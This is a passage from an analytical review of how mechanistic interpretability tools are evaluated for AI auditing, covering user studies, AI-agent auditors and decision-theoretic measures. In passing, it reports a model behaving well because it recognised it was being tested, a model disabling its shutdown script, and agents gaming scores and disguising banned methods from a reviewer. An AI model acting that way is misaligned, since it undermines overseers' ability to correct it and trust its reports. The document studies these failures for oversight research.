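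Fatigue is easy to overlook when the auditors are AI agents, but people get tired and skim. People also learn, and after a month with an SAE an auditor may know which labels to ignore. An agent that starts from scratch on each audit reproduces neither effect, so its uplift might match that of a rested person who is new to the tool, but not that of someone who is tired or experienced.

Trust in a tool may be the hardest difference to predict between human and AI auditors. Yoo's auditor accepted nearly anything in the right format, and people might do the same. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people look for failures in an AI shopping assistant, both with and without help from AI agents. With help, the average success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but they often accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with few changes.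 Those verdicts and reports were fluent text, and a list of SAE features might make people more sceptical or might impress them. If people trust a misleading tool more than an agent does, tests on agents will make the tool look safer than it is.

Researchers have directly compared AI and human participants in studies of ordinary explainable AI. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues found that language models could reproduce most of one user study's conclusions. Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models against five published human studies. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the AI ranks the explanations in the same order as people did, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The average was 0.65, and individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88.

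That is encouraging, but three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ordering of three has a one-in-six chance of matching the human order exactly. Agreement also depended on the task. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human order perfectly in a study of teaching and a study of when to rely on AI advice, but its correlation was −0.5 in a study where people used explanations to improve a model, which is the closest of the five to debugging. A good ranking also doesn't show whether the best explanation helps people by one percentage point or by twenty. Kenny and colleagues recommend AI stand-ins as a supplement to user studies and don't expect them to replace those studies.

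Nobody appears to have measured the uplift from the same mechanistic interpretability tool in both people and AI agents. The closest case is the model with the hidden objective, which Anthropic's researchers gave to AI agents after human teams had audited it. But no human team had the same access without the interpretability tools, so the human game produced no measure of uplift to compare with an agent's.

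## The case for judging interpretability by its usefulness

Olah and colleagues rejected usefulness as a standard in 2020 because they wanted to know whether statements about a network were true. Other researchers have since argued that interpretability should be judged by what people can do with it. If they are correct, auditing games measure the right kind of thing, unlike reconstruction scores and most case studies.

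### The argument step by step

Interpretability research is usually motivated by something it should make possible, such as catching a deceptive model before release. Proponents argue that researchers should therefore judge their methods on outside tasks, meaning tasks whose goals don't refer to interpretability. One example is getting a model to lie less often, as opposed to finding the circuit for lying. A plausible explanation can be wrong, or can be right and make no difference to anything, and they say only performance on an outside task exposes these failures.

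The conclusion applies to anyone who justifies the work by its benefits for safety, but not to someone who only wants to know how a network represents grammar, because that person doesn't share the argument's premise.

There is good evidence that plausible explanations can be wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, give the example of saliency maps, which often seemed to highlight the parts of an image that a person would consider important. But when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values, the maps barely changed, so they can't have depended much on what the network had learned.

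An explanation that is true but makes no difference is harder to recognise than a false one, because it contains no mistakes. In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asks for insights that are both true and useful, and warns that a true insight isn't necessarily useful.

The word "only" makes the argument too strong. Checks from inside the field can also be good tests. Researchers exposed the problem with saliency maps by scrambling the network, and Olah's handmade curve detectors were another good inside check. Success on an outside task also doesn't prove that the explanation behind it is true. A steering vector labelled "honesty" might make a model's answers more accurate by making the model more cautious. But no inside check can show that an explanation is worth having, because that depends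 on the task as well as the model. A researcher who claims that a method is useful therefore has to show it on an outside task, and success there is also some evidence that the explanation is true.

### From finding bugs to actionability

Stephen Casper of MIT made an engineer's version of this argument on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research. He said interpretability was good for "finding bugs and guiding the fixing of these bugs". He also approved of using it to settle legal accountability, but didn't expect that to prevent a catastrophe. Other methods, including ordinary testing, also find bugs, so the value of an interpretability tool lies in finding what they miss. Orgad and colleagues cite Casper's 2023 writing for the point that weak evaluation holds back practical tools. His team attempted a stronger evaluation in an experiment with planted image triggers, which scored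 tools by whether people could identify a known bug.

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better with other methods. It has since become fairly standard to ask for comparisons with those methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the current frontier of mechanistic research as developing scalable techniques that beat black-box baselines at finding and fixing flaws.

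In December 2025, Nanda's team announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now starts from a goal that matters for advanced AI, which it calls a North Star, and looks for a proxy task on which it can measure progress today. Success on a good proxy would persuade the researchers that they were closer to the goal. The team tries simple methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only when those fail.

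Its experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them, at first trying to reduce reconstruction error while keeping few features active. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't say how low the error had to be or what a lower one would let them do. They learned more from applying SAEs to specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. Nanda now thinks SAEs are good for suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what is going on, but work less well than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

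Direct comparisons support the unfavourable half of that verdict, while the favourable half rests more on discoveries that researchers made with the tool themselves. AuditBench gives some reason to doubt the favourable half, because SAEs gave its agent little help in discovering an unknown behaviour, a task that should have suited them.

Google DeepMind's main example of useful work comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before release, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's group took the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and subtracted its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user, which gave them a direction for test awareness. They then steered the model away from that direction, using the same arithmetic as Diallo's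 emotion vectors with the sign reversed, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The group had repaired an important test despite a very incomplete understanding of the model. SAEs did no better than the vector from one pair of prompts. Still, the model may not misbehave at the same 8% rate outside a test. Google DeepMind notes that side effects of the steering itself are hard to rule out, and several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, one of the behaviours the tests looked for.

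Orgad and colleagues offer a more general standard. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide actions towards goals outside interpretability, and they rate it on concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action. A remark that the findings "could inform safety research" scores low, and exact instructions score high. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. A paper that proposes a detailed way of checking scientific models but never tries it is concrete but unvalidated. Researchers do not always meet the standard even when they aim for it. Of the submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

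The paper's definition of an action is stricter than its examples. Orgad and colleagues define an action as a decision that people make in response to an insight and would not have made otherwise. Showing what people would have done without the insight requires a comparison condition, but they rate the AlphaZero chess study, which had no comparison group, highly on validation. They also advise researchers to carry out the proposed action themselves where possible and demonstrate its effects. This is better than leaving the action untested, but the person using the insight is still the researcher.

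### Usefulness with and without a user

Judging interpretability by its usefulness doesn't necessarily require user studies. Suppose a probe reads a model's activations and flags outputs that are likely to be harmful. Researchers can run it on 10,000 outputs they have already classified, then count how many harmful ones it catches and how many harmless ones it flags. This tests the probe on an outside task without needing anyone to use it.

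Orgad and colleagues similarly vary their measures according to how an insight is used. When an insight leads to a change in a model's output, they want it compared with ordinary methods such as prompting, on standard measures such as accuracy. When people use explanations to make decisions, the most direct measure is whether they decide better or faster, or rely on the model more appropriately. Orgad and colleagues say that measuring this typically requires human subjects, and call such studies critical because earlier work suggests that explanations don't reliably improve performance.

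The proposed uses of interpretability can be sorted by what a test of each would have to measure.

| Proposed use | What a test would measure | Does the test need people as users? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking harmful outputs with a probe | Harmful outputs caught and harmless ones blocked | No |
| Steering a model during a safety test | Rate of bad behaviour with and without steering | No |
| Editing a model to remove a behaviour | The behaviour and the model's other abilities afterwards | No |
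| Equipping an AI auditor | Faults the agent finds with and without the tool | No |
| Equipping a human auditor | Faults people find with and without the tool | Yes |
| Showing users when to trust an answer | Quality of the users' decisions | Yes |
| Teaching experts what a model knows | The experts' later performance | Yes |
| Informing a regulator | Quality of the regulator's decisions | Yes |

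The same technique can appear in both halves of the table. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 outputs are harmful, and that the probe catches 95% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. On average it will flag 9.5 harmful outputs and about 200 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in twenty is correct. These figures describe the result if the system blocks every flagged output automatically. If the flags go to a reviewer, the result also depends on how the reviewer responds to them, and the reviewer may start dismissing flags after the first hundred false alarms. Measuring that effect would require an experiment comparing reviewers who see the flags with reviewers who don't.

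One of Google DeepMind's suggested proxy tasks does involve people. Researchers who don't know a model's planted goal try to extract it, as in the game run by Marks's team. But such a game isn't a controlled user study without a comparison group, and Google DeepMind also allows AI agents to replace the researchers.

A team can therefore follow the pragmatic advice and never learn whether its tools help anyone else. That does not matter if it builds probes that block outputs automatically, but if it says that its tools will help human auditors, it has not yet tested that claim.

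### The basic-science reply

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answered Nanda's team with a story about Venetian glass. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were producing lenses for spectacles, an obviously useful product. In 1609 Galileo ground his own lenses from Murano glass and built a telescope that magnified twenty times. He showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to learn what thinking is, and that researchers should take it even without a practical reason.

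Richard Ngo had objected to Charbel-Raphaël's post on similar grounds in 2023. He argued that new science shouldn't be judged by its foreseeable impact, because people can hardly imagine what a breakthrough will make possible until it happens. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) gives the examples of number theory, which seemed irrelevant until modern encryption, and information theory, which seemed irrelevant until digital communication. These examples, like Olah's microscope, include only cases that worked out.

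This is a strong argument against cutting off research just because nobody can name an application, but a weaker one against testing a tool that already exists. Galileo's telescope had passed an outside test before he aimed it at Jupiter. Other people had compared the view through it with what they could see unaided, and a few hours later they could check it against the ships themselves. Anyone who doubted the moons he reported could take that test into account.

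Bau's own priorities also give him a reason to want user studies. He divides his lab's research into detecting deception, the science of thinking, and helping people understand the world as AI becomes more capable. He considers the last of these the most important, gives the chess study as an example, and says the field doesn't do enough of it. Measuring improvements in human insight requires human participants, so Bau needs them more than the pragmatists do, since many of their proxy tasks can be scored automatically.

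The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bau, Casper and Nanda all co-authored the review by Sharkey and colleagues. In reply to Bau, Orgad's team says it wants the field to track what its insights make possible, not to require every project to be immediately useful. Google DeepMind lets its researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally two weeks, and then asks for an objective test of what they think they have learned. Correctly predicting the effect of an intervention can be enough, if the prediction is about the model's behaviour and not just interpretability concepts.

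The time limit is more contentious than the test. Lindsey's group began its work on Sonnet 4.5 by asking what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Researchers on another project Lindsey supervised spent a month or two exploring what a model's "Assistant" character consists of before they found something to test. A strict two-week limit might have ended that project. Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's group can be less strict about time because the group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

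*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a 2026 position paper, proposes a compromise based on Donald Stokes's work on how basic and applied science relate. In use-inspired basic research, researchers choose a practical problem but try to understand the phenomena behind it deeply. Ideally, they find solutions that generalise and know where those solutions should and shouldn't work. For example, the steering of Sonnet 4.5 worked on that one model, and a deeper understanding of test awareness might help researchers predict whether it will work on the next.

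Some researchers find use-inspired research insufficient because they think genuine safety requires a complete understanding of the model. Barez and colleagues treat how to divide resources between ambitious and pragmatic work as an open, nontechnical question.

### A few applications and the pragmatic trap

Even by the usefulness standard, a few successful applications may not prove much. Researchers usually choose the tasks on which they demonstrate a method. Suppose instead that they drew three tasks at random from all those that matter to overseers, and the method outperformed the alternatives on all three. A method that does best on a share *p* of all tasks would achieve this with probability *p*³, which equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 0.37. So even three successes out of three could not rule out, at the usual 5% level, that the method does best on only 37% of tasks.

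A method can also score well on a task without doing what researchers want. Google DeepMind gives the hypothetical example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. Orgad and colleagues therefore ask whether a finding carries over to other models, model sizes and inputs without researchers having to rediscover it each time. These problems are reasons to use more tasks, and more varied ones, but they don't make a reconstruction score a better measure of usefulness.

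In the 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh worries that this standard harms research on understanding. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, but under the pragmatic approach the results have to compete with those of black-box methods, which avoid that effort. Projects survive by winning this competition, whether or not they teach anyone much about the model. Yogesh describes two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for improving a chosen measure, and expects researchers who try to use both to end up using only the second.

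The post's example is the natural-language autoencoder, one of the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the explanation may describe structure that isn't there. Yogesh concludes that the tool fails as a way to understand the model and may also fail as a way to monitor it.

Yogesh is right that measures of understanding and usefulness differ, and researchers should report both. But comparing interpretability with black-box methods is fair if the goal is oversight, because an overseer with limited resources has to choose between methods, and a method that needs more resources should have to justify them. An outside task can also give a numerical measure of understanding. Karvonen's predictors had to say which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour, and they did no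 better with the natural-language autoencoder than without it, which is a poor result for understanding. Yogesh also worries that reviewers and managers will ignore insights that come without such numbers, but offers no data on whether they do.

### Whether anyone can explain a large model

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a compact explanation of a large model is possible. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of at least a billion. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, a vastly smaller model might have done the same job. A summary can keep the main patterns, but it loses the edge cases, where the risks often are.

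This is a persuasive argument against a complete explanation of a model that a person could understand, but an explanation of one behaviour has much less to cover. Google DeepMind found a short one when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The cause was a conflict between its instructions to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers told the model that shutdown took priority, it always complied. But they found the explanation by reading the model's written reasoning, so the case supports compact explanations but not mechanistic methods.

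The size limit matters only if a person has to read the explanation. A probe or a steering vector can use thousands of numbers that nobody summarises. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour representation engineering, which detects or changes traits such as honesty through patterns of activity across many neurons. The vector that repaired the Sonnet 4.5 test was very similar. Their argument therefore applies most strongly to the uses in the lower half of the table.

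They also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining things leads learners to look for general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions. Experimenters could test whether this happens in oversight by giving some auditors a correct but simplified explanation of a model and counting the exceptions they miss. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants were worse at noticing a model's large mistakes when they could see how it worked, which is already a reason to take the risk seriously.

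Potts is more optimistic about explaining large models. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed systems that people built, and that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. This answers the worry that researchers can't access the relevant facts, but not the worry about compression, because a system can have no short description even when researchers can inspect every detail of it.

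Potts also disputes the claim that interpretability has produced no improvements. He points out that the discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better designs for another family of language models. Such cases are hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Hiscott's description of the field's returns as "roughly nonexistent". But the gains Potts lists are improvements in models, and they don't show that an explanation helps a person supervise one.

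On safety, Potts concedes most of the sceptics' case. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, mechanistic analysis played no part in warning of the problem or fixing it. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story to point to. He said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour for now, and invest in interpretability for when such tests began to fail. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 the following month, after one such test had failed and steering had partly repaired it.

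## The objection that the tools are too immature to test

A researcher can expect interpretability to prove useful eventually and still think it is too early for controlled user studies. The argument for waiting has four parts. Better tools will soon replace today's, so a study would describe tools nobody uses any more. Hardly anyone has had enough practice to use the tools well, so a study would mostly measure inexperience. Readers would conclude from a null result that the whole approach fails, when the cause might be an awkward interface or a badly chosen task. And specialists who run or take part in a study could have spent that time building better tools.

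### The argument in print

The objection is mostly implicit. The closest published statement comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who think researchers may evaluate methods that are "not yet mature" without human participants. They add that even simple experiments on people take time, money and ethical approval, which may be beyond a machine learning researcher's resources. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a short survey, goes slightly further and calls evaluation without people arguably the most appropriate kind for early feasibility studies.

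Researchers who use this allowance still have to choose a good proxy. In one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples, a researcher shows that a new method gives sparser explanations than its rivals, assuming that earlier human experiments have shown that sparsity helps. For SAEs, researchers would first have to show that people understand a model better when fewer features are active.

An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, similarly argues that summary statistics can mislead researchers in a young field. Researchers in mature fields have agreed on which statistics to report and know their pitfalls. In a young field, a statistic may not measure what researchers think it measures, or may hide the complexity they are trying to study. The average score in a user study is a summary statistic, so it carries the same risks.

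Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues for building better tools first in the 2025 post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao wants knowledge that will still apply to future AI systems, which may differ greatly from current ones. Gao proposes measuring progress with tests internal to the field, such as whether a circuit still accounts for a behaviour when researchers disable everything outside it. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest such tests Gao can think of, so researchers have to use weaker tests. Researchers who share this assessment have a good reason not to recruit auditors for user studies yet.

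Yet some of Gao's evidence is about people, since Gao reports that the newest circuits are often simple enough to understand fully with a day's work. Experimenters could check this by giving newcomers a day to study a circuit and then asking them to predict what removing a component would do.

The immaturity objection also fits poorly with claims that the tools have succeeded. Potts, for example, cites a method for explaining image models that its inventors used in 2013 to find a state-of-the-art classifier. If a method was that useful in 2013, the field as a whole isn't too young to test, and the objection can only apply to particular tools. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* said in 2023 that most mechanistic work wasn't yet aimed at being useful. That would excuse such work from a test of usefulness, but researchers then can't claim that it helps overseers.

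### What a null result can mean

Researchers can examine the worry about misread null results more precisely than the rest of the objection. Hullman notes that a tool might not improve people's decisions because the technique failed, the task was too easy or too hard, or the participants assumed a different scoring rule from the one the researchers applied. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory to separate these possibilities in *Explanations are a Means to an End*.

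They begin by specifying the decision task. Suppose an auditor has to say whether a model's training data included toxic comments. The state *s* is the truth, which the auditor doesn't know. The possible actions *a* are to flag the model or pass it. A scoring rule *u*(*a*, *s*) gives the score for each action in each state, here 1 if the auditor is right and 0 if not. The prior is the probability of each state before the auditor sees any evidence. The signal *v* is whatever the auditor sees, such as a prompt, the model's reply and an explanation.

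Two scores follow from this description before anyone recruits a participant:

prior score = maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

best achievable score = Eᵥ{maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *v*]}

E stands for an average. The prior score is what someone would get by ignoring the evidence and always taking the action that does best on average. If half of all models had toxic training data, that person would score 0.50. The best achievable score is what an ideal reasoner would get by knowing exactly how the evidence relates to the truth and picking the best action for each signal. If the evidence settled the question in 80% of audits and left the odds even in the rest, the ideal reasoner would score 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

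The next quantity is how much people already extract from the evidence unaided. Guo and colleagues calculate it as the score the ideal reasoner would get if its only evidence were people's unaided decisions. This score can differ from people's raw accuracy. If auditors are right only 30% of the time on a yes-or-no question with even odds, the ideal reasoner can reverse their answers and be right 70% of the time. When the odds are even and people do better than chance, the score equals their accuracy. Subtracting it from the best achievable score gives the most that any tool could add.

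The behavioural value of an explanation is people's average score with the explanation minus their average score without it. Measuring it requires a controlled user study. The other quantities help us interpret the result, as in these two invented audits.

| | Informative task | Uninformative task |
|---|---|---|
| Prior score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best achievable score | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| People without the tool | 0.62 | 0.62 |
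| People with the tool | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Most that a tool could add | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Behavioural value | 0.04 | 0.00 |

In the informative task, the tool adds 0.04 of a possible 0.28, or one seventh. The evidence could support much better decisions, so the tool, the display or the users' training is at fault. In the uninformative task, even a perfect tool could have added only 0.02, so the result is almost no evidence about this tool. If each participant made a single judgement, the experimenters would need about 9,100 people per group to reliably detect a gain of 0.02.

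The objection is right about some null results, but researchers can often identify uninformative tasks in advance and avoid them. Guo and colleagues recommend first piloting a task on people who don't have the explanation.

Positive results can mislead too. Suppose 80% of the models in a study are clean, and participants aren't told this prior. Always answering "clean" would score 0.80, but people who assume even odds might score 0.62. Any tool that made them answer "clean" more often would raise their score, even if it didn't help them tell clean models from the others. Guo and colleagues regard a task as badly designed if people could improve just by learning the prior. Hullman says experimenters must at least tell participants the possible states, the available actions, the scoring rule and the prior, and criticizes user studies for often applying a different scoring rule from the one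 they describe, or not describing one at all.

The best achievable score is the hardest quantity to estimate. Every long text is unique, so an ideal reasoner fitted to a set of labelled examples could memorise the answers and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar examples, learning the odds for each group from part of the data, and testing those odds on the rest. Grouping loses detail, so a person who reads the original texts closely could in principle score higher than the estimate. A low estimate therefore suggests a problem with the task but doesn't prove that the evidence is worthless.

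### When an explanation can add information

Guo and colleagues also prove a result that seems to leave explanations with little to do. For the ideal reasoner, an explanation adds nothing:

R(input, output, explanation) = R(input, output)

R is the best score achievable with the evidence in brackets. The proof depends on defining an explanation as something calculated from the model's input and output. An ideal reasoner who has both could work out the explanation, so seeing it can't improve the reasoner's decisions. For example, outlining the important region of an X-ray adds no facts about the patient. A real doctor may still benefit from the outline, because people overlook things.

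Hullman concludes that the ceiling depends on the task and is the same for every explanation method. This is convincing when the model is fixed and the unknown is a fact about the world, such as whether a patient is ill.

In an audit, however, the unknown is a property of the model. Suppose an auditor has one of two models, with even odds, and only one of them has a hidden fault. Both give the same reply to every prompt the auditor tries, so even an ideal reasoner who sees only the inputs and outputs would score 0.50. If some feature is active only in the faulty model, seeing whether it is active raises the score to 1.00. The explanation comes from the model's activations, which nobody can reconstruct from the text without already knowing which model wrote it. The assumption behind the proof therefore fails, and an explanation can add information that the conversation doesn't contain.

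Guo and colleagues' own audit has this structure. They chose one of two models at random for each prompt, so the prompt alone gave no information about which model had answered. Their estimate of the ceiling is still usable because their procedure separates the examples by output and explanation before grouping the inputs, which in effect counts the explanation as part of the evidence. But the claim that the ceiling is the same for every method doesn't carry over to audits.

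Experimenters who test white-box tools should therefore estimate two ceilings, one for the conversations alone and one for the conversations plus the tool's output. If the two are close, the tool may save auditors effort but can't tell them much that a perfect reader of the same conversations would miss. The gap also depends on how many prompts the auditor can try. With unlimited prompts, an ideal reasoner would eventually find any input on which the two models behave differently. Inspecting the model's internals can help most when prompts are limited, because an auditor with one afternoon may never find a rare trigger.

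### An SAE audit without human participants

The audit was a small version of the game with the hidden objective. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones, then used an SAE with 8,192 features to explain how each model processed a prompt. The auditor received a prompt, the model's continuation and labels for one to five of the most important features. In the comparison without features, it received only the prompt and continuation.

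| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The team estimated that three features already contained nearly all the information needed to reach the best achievable score, but the auditor gained only 0.02 from them. This gap suggests that the auditor failed to use information that was there. Without the best achievable score for comparison, the small gains would look like evidence that SAE features contain little information about a model's training. Guo and colleagues propose interventions such as training to help people use the information better.

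However, the auditor was Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters that the team used to simulate human decisions. The same model had written the feature labels. The results describe one AI auditor and don't show how much people would gain.

The wording of the instructions also weakens the comparison. When Qwen received features, its instructions began by telling it that it was a model security analyst. The instructions without features omitted that sentence, so the role may account for part of each difference, though it can't explain why the gains grew with the number of features. Both sets of instructions asked whether the model was "toxic/harmful", but the team scored the answers by what the model had been trained on, and neither set stated the prior or the scoring rule. By Hullman's own minimum standard, the auditor didn't receive a fully defined decision problem. The experiment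 works well as a demonstration of the framework, but it is weak evidence about SAEs.

### What happened to older explanation methods

Researchers have tested older explanation methods on people many times, and the results give some idea of what to expect from early trials of mechanistic interpretability tools. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined experiments on decisions people made with help from AI. According to Guo and colleagues, it covered 370 studies, about half of which provided explanations, and the explanations didn't significantly improve the decisions.

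An average over so many tasks can't show whether the explanations were poor or the tasks left little to gain from even good ones. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations could have helped a lot in one but only a little in the other.

In the first, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. People can already tell whether a review is favourable, and the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what their unaided decisions reflected. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted the result before anyone ran the study.

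In the other experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. They were bad at this without help, capturing only about a fifth of the possible improvement over the prior score. Here the explanations helped. Examples of similar reviews raised accuracy by 0.08, and a heatmap of the words most important to the AI's prediction raised it by 0.10.

The study also tested a placebo heatmap that highlighted random words, and it raised accuracy by 0.07. The confidence intervals are 0.07 to 0.13 for the real heatmap and 0.03 to 0.10 for the random one, so it isn't clear that the real one was better. If the estimates are taken at face value, the choice of words accounts for only 0.03 of the real heatmap's 0.10 gain, but without the placebo the whole gain would have looked like an effect of the explanation.

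Random highlights might have made people read more slowly. They might also have made the AI's predictions look better supported, so that people followed them more often. That would raise accuracy if the AI judges hotel reviews better than people do. In an audit, the same effect could be dangerous, because people are supposed to be checking the AI.

Experimenters in mechanistic interpretability should likewise include a placebo and choose tasks on which unaided people fall well short of the best achievable score. The discouraging average applies less clearly, because the older methods mostly explained a fixed model's prediction about something in the world. In that case the proof holds, and an explanation can only repackage information people already have, but a white-box tool in an audit can give people new information. The meta-analysis is still a good reason not to assume that an accurate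 explanation will improve decisions.

The older field's history also suggests that a null result is in more danger of being ignored than of discrediting an entire approach. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team reported in 2018 that transparency made people worse at noticing a model's mistakes, and researchers carried on developing explanation methods.

### Testing tools that will soon be out of date

Guo and colleagues' framework also helps with the worry that tools will be replaced, because the prior score, people's unaided performance, and the ceiling for conversations alone don't depend on the tool. A team that has built a set of models with planted faults, and measured what people find in them without help, can reuse both to test the next tool. The baseline needs an occasional update because auditors' ordinary methods also improve.

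Experimenters can vary how much experience users have with a tool. They could give one group the tool with brief instructions, a second group the same tool with several days of training, and a third group equally long training in black-box methods. If only the second group outperformed the third, the tool's developers would know that it works but takes time to learn. If neither group outperformed the third on a task with plenty of room for improvement, inexperience would be a much less plausible explanation.

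Studies with experts do take up a lot of their time, but some safety researchers have found them worthwhile. To compare AI agents with human experts in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) recruited 28 people who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the problems in the study. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the team's rate for human researchers was $150 an hour. If all 30 ideas they submitted had taken the full eight hours, the total would have been $36,000. That is a lot for a graduate student but small compared with the work Google DeepMind's team put into SAEs during 2024 before it changed direction.

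Waiting makes the most sense when a tool can't yet do the job that a study would test. Gao's simple circuits, for instance, come from small models that researchers train from scratch to be interpretable. Nobody can give an auditor such a circuit for a commercial model, so testing whether it helps them audit one would be pointless today. But researchers have already built and shared interfaces for SAEs, the logit lens and steering, and some recommend these tools for auditing. Once developers recommend a tool for a job, its immaturity is no longer a reason to put off testing it for that job.

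### If AI agents are the users

A separate objection is that the tools should be tested, but not with human participants. If AI agents do the auditing, whether people can read SAE features may matter as little as whether they can read machine code.

Some researchers already design predictive models for AI readers. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes models built to be easy for language models to interpret, and tests them with language models as the readers. The paper leaves it to future user studies to determine how well those tests measure readability for people.

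Chen and colleagues provide better support for the objection, because their agents did research that people would otherwise do. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods and improving their scores on public safety benchmarks. The 28 experts submitted ideas for seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

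Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison gave the agents an advantage. People couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents' methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on larger models, so the improvements weren't limited to the tests used to develop them.

Interpretability played a small part in this work. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, some of the agents' methods edited a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing requests. Interpretability researchers had discovered that such directions exist, and an agent used the discovery without anyone having to read an explanation. If most safety work goes this way, human user studies will matter less and tests with AI agents will matter more. The tools have not done especially well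 in those tests so far.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people still decided which kinds of misbehaviour to study, chose and validated the benchmarks, and set the rules. Chen and colleagues note that agents have no target to optimise for when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. A good score can also be misleading, as Anthropic found when Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised its tests. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Chen's team rejected any solution that made the model more aware of being tested, a rule that depended on people already knowing about the problem.

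People also have to decide whether to believe the agents' accounts of their own work. A monitoring system flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans, for instance by disguising a banned method. The reviewer and the system that confirmed the cheating were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, like the agents, so they may share the agents' blind spots and have missed other cheating. Each agent also had to write a short paper on its method before seeing any results, so that a person could understand and check the method. A user study could test whether a person reading one of these papers would notice a disguised step.

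*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this kind of checking may be difficult even if no agent cheats. Much research on making AI safe involves tasks without a clear test of success. Automated work on these tasks could look convincing but contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, so everyone could end up trusting an unsafe system. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using benchmarks, and they limit their conclusions to failures that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure.

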